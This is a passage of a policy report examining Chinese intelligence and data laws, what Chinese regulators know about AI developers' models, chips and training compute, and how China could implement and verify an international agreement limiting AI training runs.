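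Even if Daum is right, the other provisions matter only if they contain real limits. Article 8 of the National Intelligence Law requires the agencies to respect human rights and lawful interests, but it doesn't name anything they may not request. The "strict approval procedures" in the Data Security Law look more promising. DigiChina's *Five Important Takeaways From China's Draft Data Security Law* suggested that the procedures could be a step towards limiting Article 14. But the final law didn't spell them out, and if only officials can read them, they will restrain intelligence officers only if the officers' superiors enforce them.

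Daum also relies on the purpose of intelligence work. According to China Justice Observer's summary of the law, intelligence bodies collect information about harmful acts by foreign organisations and individuals, or by people in China whom foreigners direct, fund or collude with. If that were all they did, they couldn't use the law in a purely domestic matter, such as a start-up with Chinese investors that trained a larger model than the rules allowed. This is a reasonable reading of Article 11, which sets out the task. But Article 11 doesn't contain the word "only", and an officer could cite Article 2, under which intelligence work also supplies information for major state decisions.

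### The opinions Huawei submitted

Huawei used legal advice to support its position that Chinese law couldn't force it to put backdoors (hidden means of access) into its equipment. According to the Financial Times, it commissioned a 37-page opinion from Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, and submitted it to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in May 2018. In January 2019 it told the UK parliament that Clifford Chance, a London-based firm, had reviewed the opinion.

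The review was weaker support than it sounded. Sinopsis, a project that researches Chinese influence abroad, found in *Lawfare by proxy* that Clifford Chance had told readers not to treat the review as a legal opinion on how Chinese law applies. Huawei's promotional material in Poland nevertheless included it among its "independent legal opinions". Sinopsis also questioned Zhong Lun's independence, because the firm's managing partner was a deputy Party secretary.

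The opinion is weak evidence that Huawei's position is correct, because it is hard to imagine a large Beijing firm publishing the opposite conclusion, that the state can make Huawei spy on its customers. It is still a useful guide to the arguments for that position, since Party membership doesn't make a legal analysis wrong and Chinese lawyers know Chinese law better than most of its foreign critics.

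Huawei's legal opinion did not persuade the FCC (2020). In its order designating Huawei a threat to US communications networks, it cited Chinese laws that oblige the company to cooperate, and added "the Chinese government's general non-adherence to the law in any event". If the government ignores its own law, a better legal opinion would not have helped Huawei.

### Data held abroad

The Chinese government says it doesn't use companies to collect data from other countries unlawfully. In March 2019 Zhang Yesui, a vice-minister of foreign affairs, accepted that organisations and citizens must assist intelligence work, but said that China "asks companies to strictly abide by local laws" abroad, the Financial Times reported. The government has also said publicly that it "has not asked and will not ask" companies for data stored in other countries if supplying it would involve backdoors or breaking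 local law. Neither assurance covers data inside China.

TikTok made a detailed legal argument for this position before the Data Protection Commission, the Irish regulator that supervises it for the European Union. TikTok said it kept European users' data on servers in the United States, Singapore and Malaysia. Staff of its parent group, ByteDance, could open the data remotely from China. EU law allowed this remote access only if the data remained about as well protected as it would be in Europe.

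According to the Data Protection Commission's *In the matter of TikTok Technology Limited* (2025), TikTok conceded in its own assessments that no judge or other independent body has to approve a Chinese agency's request in advance, and that the agencies mostly don't publish their criteria for approving one. They can also impose secrecy, so the person affected may never find out. TikTok still argued that "support" and "assistance", properly interpreted, did not appear to include handing over personal information. That is hard to reconcile with Article 16 of the National Intelligence Law, which lets officers read and take files.

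TikTok's main defence was that Chinese officials have no power to enforce Chinese law abroad. Ke Xu, a Chinese law professor whose opinion TikTok submitted, distinguished this from the power to judge conduct abroad. China's Criminal Law, for example, covers some crimes that foreigners commit abroad against Chinese citizens. But Xu argued that if officials made an employee in Beijing fetch a file from a server in Singapore, they would be exercising Chinese state power in Singapore, so they would have to ask Singapore for the file through a treaty or diplomatic channel. Xu knew of no case in which officials had tried to compel such a disclosure, and Clifford Chance, which also gave TikTok a report, hadn't seen one either.

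Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, notes that several Chinese security laws can apply outside China, a point that often comes up in foreign briefings. Given the distinction above, Xu would reply that a law can apply to an act in Sweden without entitling Chinese officers to collect the evidence there.

The Irish regulator accepted that Xu had dealt with data while it was abroad, but objected that remote access brings the data into China, since an employee who opens a file in Beijing is processing it on a computer in Beijing. Officers could try to get the data from that computer without requiring anyone in Singapore to act. TikTok had asked Xu only about data stored outside China, so his opinion didn't cover this possibility, and neither did Clifford Chance's experience. TikTok's encryption didn't solve the problem either. Simmons & Simmons' *International data transfers* (2026)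 explains that the regulator regarded it as protection against unauthorised access, which does little against access that Chinese law authorises.

The regulator fined TikTok €530 million in April 2025, of which €485 million was for the transfers, and ordered it to suspend them. That month TikTok admitted that it had in fact stored some European data on servers in China. The Data Protection Commission (2025) opened a separate inquiry into this storage in July.

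TikTok appealed, but on 3 June 2026 the Irish High Court upheld the main finding, that the transfers were unlawful, in Mulcahy's *Tiktok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commission* (2026). According to Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026), the judge held that the regulator didn't have to examine Chinese law independently, because a gap in TikTok's own assessment was enough. But the judge also found that the regulator was wrong to refuse a third expert opinion on Chinese law and hadn't given reasons for dismissing TikTok's newer privacy measures. The judge therefore told the regulator to reconsider the suspension, and The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026) reported that it was doing so at the end of June. The fine stands, according to The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s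 China data-transfer ban*.

The Irish case established only that TikTok hadn't proved the data was safe, not that Chinese officers could lawfully take it. TikTok accepted in its own submissions that data stored in China is under Chinese jurisdiction. Nobody disputed this, and it is the most important point for an AI agreement. A data centre in Hangzhou keeps its training logs in China, so the territorial argument wouldn't protect them even if Xu is right about everything else.

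### What American authorities relied on

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or face a ban. The justices briefly stated that Chinese law requires ByteDance to "assist or cooperate" with intelligence work and gives the Chinese government "the power to access and control private data". The Court's source was one page of a House committee report.

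The justices had no need to go further because the case was about free speech under the US constitution, as the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* explains. They had to decide whether Congress had good enough reasons for the law, and they deferred heavily to its judgement on national security. They called its concerns about data collection "well-supported", as Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Upholds Law That Threatens US TikTok Shutdown* (2025) reported. Citing the ruling as an authority on Article 7 therefore amounts to citing the House committee.

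US counter-intelligence officials have been more cautious. In guidance for American companies, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) warned that Chinese laws "may" compel the Chinese employees of US firms to assist intelligence work. The guidance discusses the laws and their implications for business, which is a sensible basis for a warning but not evidence of how often officers make such demands.

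These bodies were all deciding how much risk to accept, and they placed the burden of proof differently. The Irish regulator required TikTok to prove that the data was protected, while the Supreme Court asked whether Congress's fears were reasonable. Neither had to decide whether a company in China may lawfully refuse an intelligence officer's request.

### How American and British laws compare

Western governments also compel companies to help their intelligence services, often in secret. The United Kingdom is a useful European comparison because its law is unusually explicit about what companies must do.

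| | China | United States | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prior court approval | None for intelligence requests | A judge for individual intelligence wiretaps, none for national security letters | A judicial commissioner for interception warrants and technical capability notices |
| Right to challenge | Complaint to the authorities, and a lawsuit over some penalties | Petition to a court before complying | Review by the minister, and a claim to a specialist tribunal |
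| Published statistics | No regular count of intelligence requests | Annual counts, including wiretap orders and national security letters | Annual counts of warrants |

In the United States, a special court must approve each wiretap under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and it can order a company to provide technical assistance. Under Section 702 of that act, which Congress renewed for two years in 2024, the court instead approves general procedures once a year, and officials choose the individual foreign targets without asking a judge. A company that receives a national security letter can ask a court to set it aside. Tanner noted that companies and foundations had brought many lawsuits challenging the letters and their secrecy clauses.

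American companies don't always win. In 2007, Yahoo refused an order issued under an earlier surveillance law and challenged it in secret proceedings, while the government sought fines of $250,000 a day. Yahoo lost in 2008 and complied, but judges outside the intelligence agencies had heard its objections and given reasons for rejecting them.

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, a minister issues an interception warrant, and a judicial commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must approve it before it takes effect, except in urgent cases. The minister can also serve a technical capability notice, which requires a company to build or keep the means of helping with future warrants. Neither China's National Intelligence Law nor its Cybersecurity Law states such a requirement as explicitly. Apple challenged such a notice over its encrypted cloud storage before the Investigatory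 Powers Tribunal, which in April 2025 rejected the government's request to keep even the bare details of the case secret.

European courts have also held the United States to the equivalence test that TikTok failed. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the main arrangement for sending personal data to America, partly because Europeans had no effective remedy against US surveillance. The US government responded by creating a Data Protection Review Court to hear their complaints. The EU's General Court has since rejected a claim that the review court isn't independent, according to Arthur Cox's *Data Transfers in 2025*, though that ruling is under appeal. The European Commission renewed its approval of the UK's data protection in December 2025.

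### Better wording or better courts

Some of a Chinese company's difficulties come from the wording of the law. The legislature could fix these by defining intelligence work, distinguishing refusal from obstruction, and specifying who must approve a request. Even under the current wording, a company has a solid reason to refuse if the Cyberspace Administration cites the National Intelligence Law, because that regulator isn't among the agencies that can use it.

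Clearer wording would do much less to protect a company from a state security organ that insisted on its request. The Counter-Espionage Law already specifies who approves a request for data, and that official is the head of the organ that wants it. Adding a right to sue wouldn't help much by itself either, because the Party commission that oversees state security also oversees the courts.

Independent courts would matter even if the legislature didn't change Article 7. A judge could adopt Daum's reading, hold that declining to help isn't obstruction, and ask to see the approval that officers claim to have. Yahoo's defeat suggests that judges would often side with the agencies. But other companies would learn from the rulings what the law required of them, and officers would have a reason to keep their requests lawful.

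Daum's arguments are probably most useful before a dispute starts. A company's lawyer can ask a local bureau to put its request in writing, cite a specific article and narrow the range of files. An officer with a weak case may settle for less or give up. If the bureau persists, the result probably depends less on what Article 7 means than on how badly the bureau wants the material and whether the company has a patron in the government more powerful than the bureau.

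## How much do Chinese authorities actually learn about AI companies?

Chinese authorities learn a great deal about the AI services that companies offer to the public. They seem to learn much less, at least routinely, about how companies train their models and how many chips they have. Outsiders know far more about the Cyberspace Administration than about the Ministry of State Security, because regulators publish lists of the services they have registered, while the intelligence agencies publish nothing about their requests.

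### Filing a chatbot

Much of what the regulator knows comes from two registers. The older one covers algorithms. Since March 2022, companies have had to file the recommendation algorithms behind any service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", meaning roughly that it could influence what large numbers of people think or do. They have ten working days from launch to describe the algorithm's type and use and submit their own assessment of its risks. In 2022, Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du of the Carnegie Endowment studied the register's user manual and found that companies also have to answer questions about their training data. The public sees only a short version of each entry.

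The register for generative AI dates from the interim measures of August 2023, and companies have to file before they launch. A company first tests its model against a technical standard. The 2024 version listed 31 risks, nearly all of them about content, such as subversion, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. The company had to ask the model at least 1,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. It also needed at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of those it was asked. Staff had to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand and find at least 96% acceptable.

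The company then applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, which runs its own tests before the national office decides. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials had tested models from ByteDance, Alibaba and the start-up Moonshot, among others. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that a team of officials had carried out the audit in a conference room at the company's office. The company failed the first time and needed months to pass.

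By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed this filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local offices had registered another 955 apps and features that run on a model already on the register. These totals include 133 services and 224 apps added in September and October.

Companies take the rules on public services seriously. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies issued rules on AI companions, which cover services offering "continuous emotional interaction", according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. ChinaTechNews' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026) reported that before the rules took effect on 15 July, ByteDance and Alibaba told users of Doubao and Qwen that they were dropping features for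 creating AI personas. In October, China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reported that enforcement had intensified, mainly because of new rules for particular sectors and for labelling AI-generated content. But officials can check a label or a companion feature by opening the app, so compliance with these rules doesn't show that officials could detect a forbidden training run.

### Software flaws, security reviews and police visits

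Since September 2021, companies have also had to report security flaws in their own software or hardware to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of discovering them. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, found that the ministry shares these reports with a national emergency-response centre, whose partners include organisations linked to the Ministry of State Security. In 2022 Microsoft said that Chinese state hackers' growing use of previously unknown flaws probably reflected the reporting rule. Microsoft inferred this from the timing, which doesn't prove that any particular report was used in an attack.

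The best-known case under this system involved Alibaba. In November 2021 an engineer at its cloud division found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used free software program, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry learned of the flaw from someone else about two weeks later. It suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months, according to Chinese media. Alibaba didn't make Log4j, so the two-day rule may not have applied, but other companies would have understood that the ministry expected to be told about flaws early.

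For an AI developer, the rule would cover a security flaw in the software that serves its model to customers. It wouldn't obviously cover a dangerous ability of the model itself, such as skill at designing pathogens, because that isn't a flaw in a network product.

Cybersecurity reviews examine a company much more closely but are rare. The Cyberspace Administration runs them together with other ministries, including the police and state security. It announced a review of the ride-hailing company Didi on 2 July 2021, two days after Didi's shares began trading in New York. Two weeks later, officials from seven agencies, including the Ministry of State Security, moved into the company's offices.

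Chinese authorities learned a great deal about Didi. In July 2022 the regulator fined the company 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, and fined its two top executives 1 million yuan each. It said that Didi had unlawfully collected 107 million pieces of passengers' facial-recognition data and almost 12 million screenshots from their phones. It also said that Didi had endangered national security, but didn't publish the details.

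The regulator dated the violations back to June 2015, six years before the review. Some of the laws Didi broke were newer than that, and officials may have known about parts of its conduct and tolerated them. Still, regulators did not properly examine China's largest ride-hailing company until it had spent years collecting data on that scale and had listed its shares abroad against their wishes. Other published reviews have involved an academic database and the American chipmaker Micron, which, like Didi, were not AI developers.

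The police have more regular contact with companies. Operators grade their computer systems from one to five by how much harm a breach would cause, and register those at level two and above with the local police. A level-three filing includes a map of the network and a list of its security products. Under 2018 Ministry of Public Security rules, officers can also inspect internet companies and data centres, in person or by probing their systems remotely. These rules cover most large AI developers and cloud providers. The police therefore get a fairly good idea of how a data centre's network is built, but they are looking for poor security and illegal content and have no particular reason to ask what the chips are computing.

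In 2015 the Ministry of Public Security announced that it would set up police offices inside major internet companies. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2017 that Alibaba had one on its Hangzhou campus, where employees told the police about suspected crimes and the police asked for data.

Officials can also summon companies and question them. In August 2025 Reuters reported that authorities had called in Tencent, ByteDance and others to explain why they were buying Nvidia's H20 chips instead of Chinese ones. This is one of the few reported cases in which officials questioned AI companies directly about chips. The purpose was to promote Chinese suppliers and reduce security risks, but officials who ask such questions will presumably also ask how many chips a company is buying.

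### The inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot

The clearest test so far of what the regulator knows about AI developers came in September 2026. In a 154-page report published on 10 September, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused seven Chinese companies of secretly passing their customers' requests to Claude and collecting its answers. According to *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic counted about 190 million exchanges, including more than 151 million by Alibaba, about 23 million by Moonshot and more than 12 million by DeepSeek. Anthropic said almost 300,000 of Moonshot's requests had come through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days.

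The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* first reported that the Cyberspace Administration summoned all seven companies and then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot, the two that Anthropic had accused of sending sensitive user data to Claude. Sputnik's retelling, *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026), added that officials went to both companies' offices and questioned executives and staff. The officials were reportedly worried that data from China's armed forces, police and businesses had reached an American company. As of 22 September, the regulator hadn't announced a penalty and neither company had commented publicly.

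The inquiry shows that the regulator can get into a leading AI company's offices within days. But it came only after a foreign competitor published the evidence, which suggests that years of filings, tests and inspections hadn't revealed a data leak on this scale, even though data leaks are a central concern for Chinese regulators.

The regulator may also have known and acted only when publicity forced it to, or another agency may have known without telling it. American law-enforcement and intelligence agencies said on 8 September that Chinese companies might have been extracting data from US models with their government's knowledge. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson told the United States not to make false accusations. Even if the agencies were right, the main AI regulator apparently didn't act on what someone in the government knew, which would still be a problem for an agreement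 that relied on that regulator.

### Party members, small shareholdings and passports

The government can learn about companies without relying on any of the security laws. A workplace with three or more Communist Party members has to form a Party organisation, and by the Party's count, 73% of private companies had one by the end of 2017. ByteDance has had a Party committee for years. In April 2018, after regulators shut down one of its apps for vulgar content, its founder publicly promised to strengthen Party work at the company.

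A Party committee gives officials a contact inside the company and a way to pass on instructions. There is very little public evidence about whether the committee at any AI developer also sends training logs to the government. Many Party members at these companies are ordinary engineers who joined the Party as students.

Small state shareholdings, often called "golden shares", are better documented because Chinese companies must register their owners. In April 2021 a company backed by a fund linked to the Cyberspace Administration bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. The Financial Times reported that state investors took a similar stake in an Alibaba subsidiary in January 2023. A director can ask for company papers and will normally hear about large investments, which could include data centres. But the state chose subsidiaries that handle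 news and video, and ByteDance has said the arrangement concerns its content business in China.

For younger AI developers, ordinary public investment may matter more. In early 2025, Zhipu, now called Z.ai, raised money from funds owned by several Chinese cities. Investors and government customers can ask for information as a condition of investing or buying, without citing any law. An article in Lawfare argues that AI companies' dependence on state resources already motivates them to follow the government's priorities. That is plausible, but a company that wants a subsidy also has a reason to exaggerate its progress, so the officials funding a project may not get the most reliable account of it.

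Limits on foreign travel became much more important in 2026. In May, Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. By late September, some executives' spouses and children reportedly needed approval too, even for short holidays (Wu, 2026, *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources). New State Council rules, in effect since 15 September, let officials stop people from leaving if their conduct could endanger China's "industrial or technological" security (AFP, 2026, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*).

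The rules are public, but only anonymous sources have described how officials apply them to AI staff. To run such a system, officials need a list of the most important people at each company. An investigator looking for someone to interview about a secret training run could start with that list, although it wouldn't show what those people are working on.

### Handovers and refusals

The best-documented handover of user data to Chinese state security is also one of the oldest. In April 2004, thirteen years before the National Intelligence Law, the Beijing State Security Bureau asked Yahoo's Chinese operation for information about an email account. Yahoo supplied it, and a court cited it as evidence when it convicted the journalist Shi Tao, who received ten years in prison for sending a Party document abroad. Yahoo's chief executive apologised to Shi's mother at a congressional hearing in 2007.

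More recent claims are harder to check:

- In 2023 Yintao Yu, a former ByteDance executive, alleged in a lawsuit that a Party committee at the company had used special access in 2018 to view data on protesters in Hong Kong. ByteDance called the claims baseless, and no court has confirmed them.
- In June 2025 an unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence agencies and sharing user information with the state. The official didn't publish evidence.
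- In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba gave the Chinese military customer data and knowledge of software flaws. Alibaba said this was false, and the newspaper couldn't verify it.

These allegations could all be true, and secrecy would make them hard to prove. But they are almost entirely about users' data. Even if Alibaba gave the army every customer's payment records, the government might still not know how many chips Alibaba was using to train its next model.

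Companies sometimes refuse to hand over data that the authorities want. In 2018 China's central bank sponsored a credit-scoring company, Baihang, and expected the large internet groups to supply it with records of their customers' loans. The Financial Times reported in September 2019 that Alibaba and Tencent, whose affiliates were among Baihang's shareholders, had refused. The records were commercially valuable, and both groups were powerful enough to delay handing them over.

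The government eventually got at least a large part of the data it wanted, but it took about two years and a political campaign against the whole industry. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and began to restructure it. In September 2021 Ant's consumer-credit service said that it was sharing its lending data with the central bank's credit system. The central bank isn't a security agency, and a request from the Ministry of State Security might have got a faster answer. No comparable refusal of a ministry request has become public, so we can't tell.

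### What officials did in 2026

In the summer of 2026, officials began to treat AI models themselves as something to protect. In early July, Reuters reported that the authorities had spent the past month meeting AI companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Three people familiar with the talks said officials were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including some not yet released.

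According to Reuters, the Ministry of Commerce led these meetings, though some accounts attribute them to the security services. Officials from the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, also attended. One source said officials discussed making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under national security law. Later that month Trivium China, a research firm, said the talks reportedly also covered chip exports and limits on sending training data and model weights abroad.

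Neither the companies nor the two government bodies responded to Reuters. At a conference in Shanghai the same month, leaders of Chinese AI labs said the government wasn't pressing them to stop releasing their models openly, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Both accounts could be true if officials were still only collecting views. New export controls on AI had followed by late October. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* said the controls did not mean the end of openly released models.

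The talks show that officials can discuss unreleased models with the companies that make them, but not how much the companies disclosed. Export controls could make some disclosure routine, since a company that needs permission to send a model abroad has to reveal that the model exists. The controls wouldn't cover models that stay inside China.

In September, Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, published an article in the Cyberspace Administration's magazine calling for closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, and faster work on laws covering both AI research and AI use. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen also wanted a platform for supervising AI security that would monitor risks and give early warnings.

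Chen's list of six risks is a good guide to what the ministry looks for. JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) reproduces the list: political rumours, cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, foreign technology monopolies, social disruption and warfare. Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model under cyberattacks. The list does not include the risk that a Chinese company trains a model too powerful for anyone to control.

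Other parts of the government do discuss that danger. Concordia AI reported in September that China's AI regulator had warned about loss of control and about AI's use in biology, and that a national standards committee had issued a new version of its AI safety framework. But Chen's call for a monitoring platform suggests that the ministry is not satisfied with what it can see now.

### Compute, chips and unreleased models

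Verifying an agreement to limit training would require knowing how much computation each company used to train a model, how many chips it has, and what it is developing but hasn't released. No published Chinese law or regulation seems to require AI developers to report any of these regularly. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks if training a general-purpose model takes more than 10^25 operations.

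Chinese regulators can get part of the way to a figure for training compute. Law firms that prepare generative AI filings have described an application form that asks about the computing resources used in training, as well as the model's architecture and the sources and size of its training data. The 2023 interim measures also let inspectors ask a provider to explain the scale of its training data and how its algorithm works. From those answers, an engineer could make a rough estimate. The usual rule is that training takes about six operations for every parameter the model uses and every token (a word or part of a word) it reads:

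training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

DeepSeek published both numbers for V3, the model underlying DeepSeek-R1. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 training operations. That is reasonably close to R1's total of about 4 × 10^24, which includes further training.

An estimate like this works only for a model that the company has filed, and only if the company's answers are true. It leaves out failed runs and experiments. It also comes too late to stop most of the training, because companies normally file when they are preparing to launch a service.

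Officials know about chips mainly through other kinds of paperwork. The government has decided which of Nvidia's chips companies may import, so it should have decent records of legal purchases, but not of smuggled chips. Large data centres also need an energy review before construction. Under rules from 2023, a project could skip a separate review if it used less than 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity and less than 1,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year. The electricity limit equals a constant draw of 570 kilowatts, enough for roughly 570 H100s, while the strict draft agreement would allow only 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. A company that rented space in an existing data centre wouldn't need a new review.

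Some of the most important chips aren't in China. The Asia Society's report from Shanghai found that Chinese companies still largely trained their most advanced models on foreign chips, accessed through partners abroad. An energy review in Hangzhou doesn't cover a cluster in Malaysia, so the government would have to ask the company that rents it.

Unreleased models are the largest gap. The 2023 interim measures don't apply to companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a lab could train a very large model, use it only for its own research and never file it. Research ethics rules in force since December 2023 come closest to covering such a model. They require institutions to register certain high-risk projects on a national platform after an ethics review. These projects include developing algorithmic models that can mobilise public opinion, so the rules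 could cover a large language model before launch. But the institution's own committee carries out the first review, and the rules set no compute threshold.

Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing who has advised on AI legislation, says China's rules on the most advanced models don't require regular attempts to make the models misbehave. The rules depend mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government", according to the summary of Zhang's views in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Officials might also struggle to judge any reports they receive. The Asia Society's roadmap for the US–China talks argues that in both countries the bodies with authority over AI lack the specialised skills to evaluate advanced models, while people with those skills often lack authority.

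The legislature could close much of the gap with a short reporting rule. It included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but hasn't published an official draft, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. One academic proposal would create a dedicated AI regulator and license high-risk activities. On 1 December 2026, the Party's main newspaper was still publishing calls for safety requirements that would connect a model's development and testing with its later use. *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (Zhang Hongshi, 2026) proposes close monitoring and audit trails for high-risk systems but doesn't mention reporting compute or chips.

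## Would these powers help China comply with an AI agreement?

The powers would greatly help the government act against companies that tried to cheat, once it had written rules on what companies must declare. China wrote such rules for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also covers private industry, and has since received more inspections than any other member. But chemical plants are easier to find than training runs, and Chinese local governments have often hidden violations from Beijing to protect companies they value.

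### From signature to inspection

Suppose China signed the strict draft agreement, which would require approval for training runs above 10^22 operations and ban those above 10^24. In the optimistic case, the government would order every developer and cloud provider to declare its chips and large training runs. Most would comply, because they need the state's permission to launch chatbots, import chips and send staff abroad.

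Officials then compare the declarations with other records, including the chatbot filings that regulators already receive. State-owned companies run almost the whole electricity grid, so officials can look for heavy users of power without asking any AI company. This would work for a cluster of several thousand chips but not for 16 H100s, which draw about as much power as a small restaurant.

If the records don't match, police or state security officers can take the company's logs and question its engineers. When foreign inspectors arrive, the government tells the company to let them in, and the company can't realistically stop the visit in court.

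The United States would find this last step harder. Under the US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, a plant owner can refuse to admit inspectors until the government gets a warrant. China issued its main regulation in 1995, but Congress didn't pass the US law until October 1998, eighteen months after the Convention took effect. The US government didn't file its industry declarations until 2000.

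### How a treaty comes to bind a company

Under the *Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties* (1990), the State Council concludes treaties, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify important ones, including any that conflict with a Chinese statute. An agreement that let foreigners inspect data centres would almost certainly need ratification for this reason. This needn't delay it much, because the Standing Committee also amends statutes and could ratify the agreement and change the conflicting laws at the same session.

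The political decision comes earlier, before a treaty is concluded. State Council rules in force since January 2023 require the government to report treaties involving vital national interests to the Party's Central Committee first, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022). Government lawyers must also review a treaty's provisions before anyone signs, and consult the Ministry of Justice if they find a conflict with domestic law. A company that disliked an AI agreement would therefore have to lobby early, probably through a friendly ministry.

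Lawyers disagree about whether a ratified treaty binds companies by itself, and China's constitution doesn't settle the question. Zhao Jianwen, a Chinese legal scholar, argued in 2010 that treaties are already part of Chinese law and rank below the constitution but above statutes. On this view, courts and officials can apply some treaties directly, while others need domestic legislation first. The Organization for the Study of Treaty Law instead describes China as mostly "dualist", meaning a treaty has no effect inside the country until the state turns it into domestic rules.

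Chinese courts haven't settled the matter either. China Justice Observer found that some had refused to apply human-rights treaties directly, and that neither the legislature nor the Supreme People's Court had taken a clear position. According to Mo's *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China* (2025), the Foreign Relations Law of 2023 was the first Chinese statute to state explicitly that treaties may not contravene the constitution. That rule doesn't settle what happens when a treaty conflicts with an ordinary statute.

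Chinese officials have used a treaty against a company at least once. In 2005 a Chinese businessman, Mr Li, announced that he owned the moon and set up a company to sell plots on it. The authorities penalised the company for violating the Outer Space Treaty, which forbids states to appropriate the moon. Two Beijing courts upheld the penalty, and the appeal court added that citizens and organisations couldn't own the moon either. Ma (2018), then a senior treaty lawyer at the Foreign Ministry, presented this as a model case in *Domestic Judges and International Law in the Practice of China*.

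The case is only partly encouraging for an AI agreement. The Outer Space Treaty contains no fines for companies, so the officials must have found the penalty in domestic law. They also didn't need technical rules to decide whether a company was selling the moon. Under an AI agreement, a cloud provider would need such rules to know how to count operations, which form to use, and whether a failed training run counts.

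The Foreign Relations Law also contains an escape clause. Article 30 commits China to fulfilling its treaty obligations in good faith, and Article 31 commits it to taking measures to implement them. But Article 31 adds that implementation "shall not undermine the sovereignty of the State, national security and public interests" (*The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China*, National People's Congress, 2023, official translation). *China's Foreign Relations Law* (Rudolf, 2023) called this the law's most concerning provision, because the state can interpret these interests broadly and change its view of what harms them.

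Article 31 wouldn't excuse a violation under international law, because China is a party to the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which forbids states to justify breaking a treaty by citing domestic law. The clause would matter more inside the government, where a ministry that wanted to keep inspectors away from a favoured developer could cite it instead of openly opposing the agreement.

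Under Article 35 of the Foreign Relations Law, the Foreign Ministry publishes binding UN Security Council sanctions in a notice that every organisation and individual in China must obey. This procedure doesn't cover an ordinary treaty with the United States. If the Security Council imposed binding sanctions to support an AI agreement, the Foreign Ministry could publish them this way, but companies would still need detailed rules for their declarations.

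### The rules China would still have to write

A State Council regulation would probably be enough to implement most of an AI agreement. The State Council can require companies to file declarations, create a licence for large training runs, and send inspectors. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, its regulations can also impose any administrative penalty except detention. China would need a statute to create a new crime or to override an existing statute. The military would need its own rules, issued by the Central Military Commission alone or jointly with the State Council.

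The Cybersecurity Law might be one obstacle, because Article 32 limits the reuse of security records to cybersecurity purposes. Compiling a declaration for a foreign treaty body is hard to describe as cybersecurity. Regulators could argue that the amended law now covers checking training runs, because its new Article 20 commits the state to "strengthen risk monitoring and assessment as well as security supervision" in AI (CSET's translation). But Article 20 is a general statement of policy that gives no agency a new power, and Article 32 still refers only to cybersecurity.

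The simplest solution is to have companies declare the information again under a regulation written for the agreement. Article 32 wouldn't apply to those declarations, because officials wouldn't have obtained them through cybersecurity work. Even without a new regulation, a company would be unlikely to win a lawsuit over the reuse of its records. The article would matter mainly in disputes between agencies, where an official who didn't want to share files with another ministry could cite it as grounds to refuse.

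The government can write such rules quickly when it wants to. The Cyberspace Administration published its draft measures on generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect that August. The chemical rules took longer. China signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, issued its regulation in December 1995 and added detailed rules in March 1997, a month before the Convention took effect.

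### The controlled-chemicals system

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, but many of the chemicals used to make them also go into pesticides, medicines and textiles. Member states therefore declare the factories that make or use such chemicals, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit some of them. An AI agreement would face a similar problem, because a company can use the same chips for a permitted model or a forbidden one.

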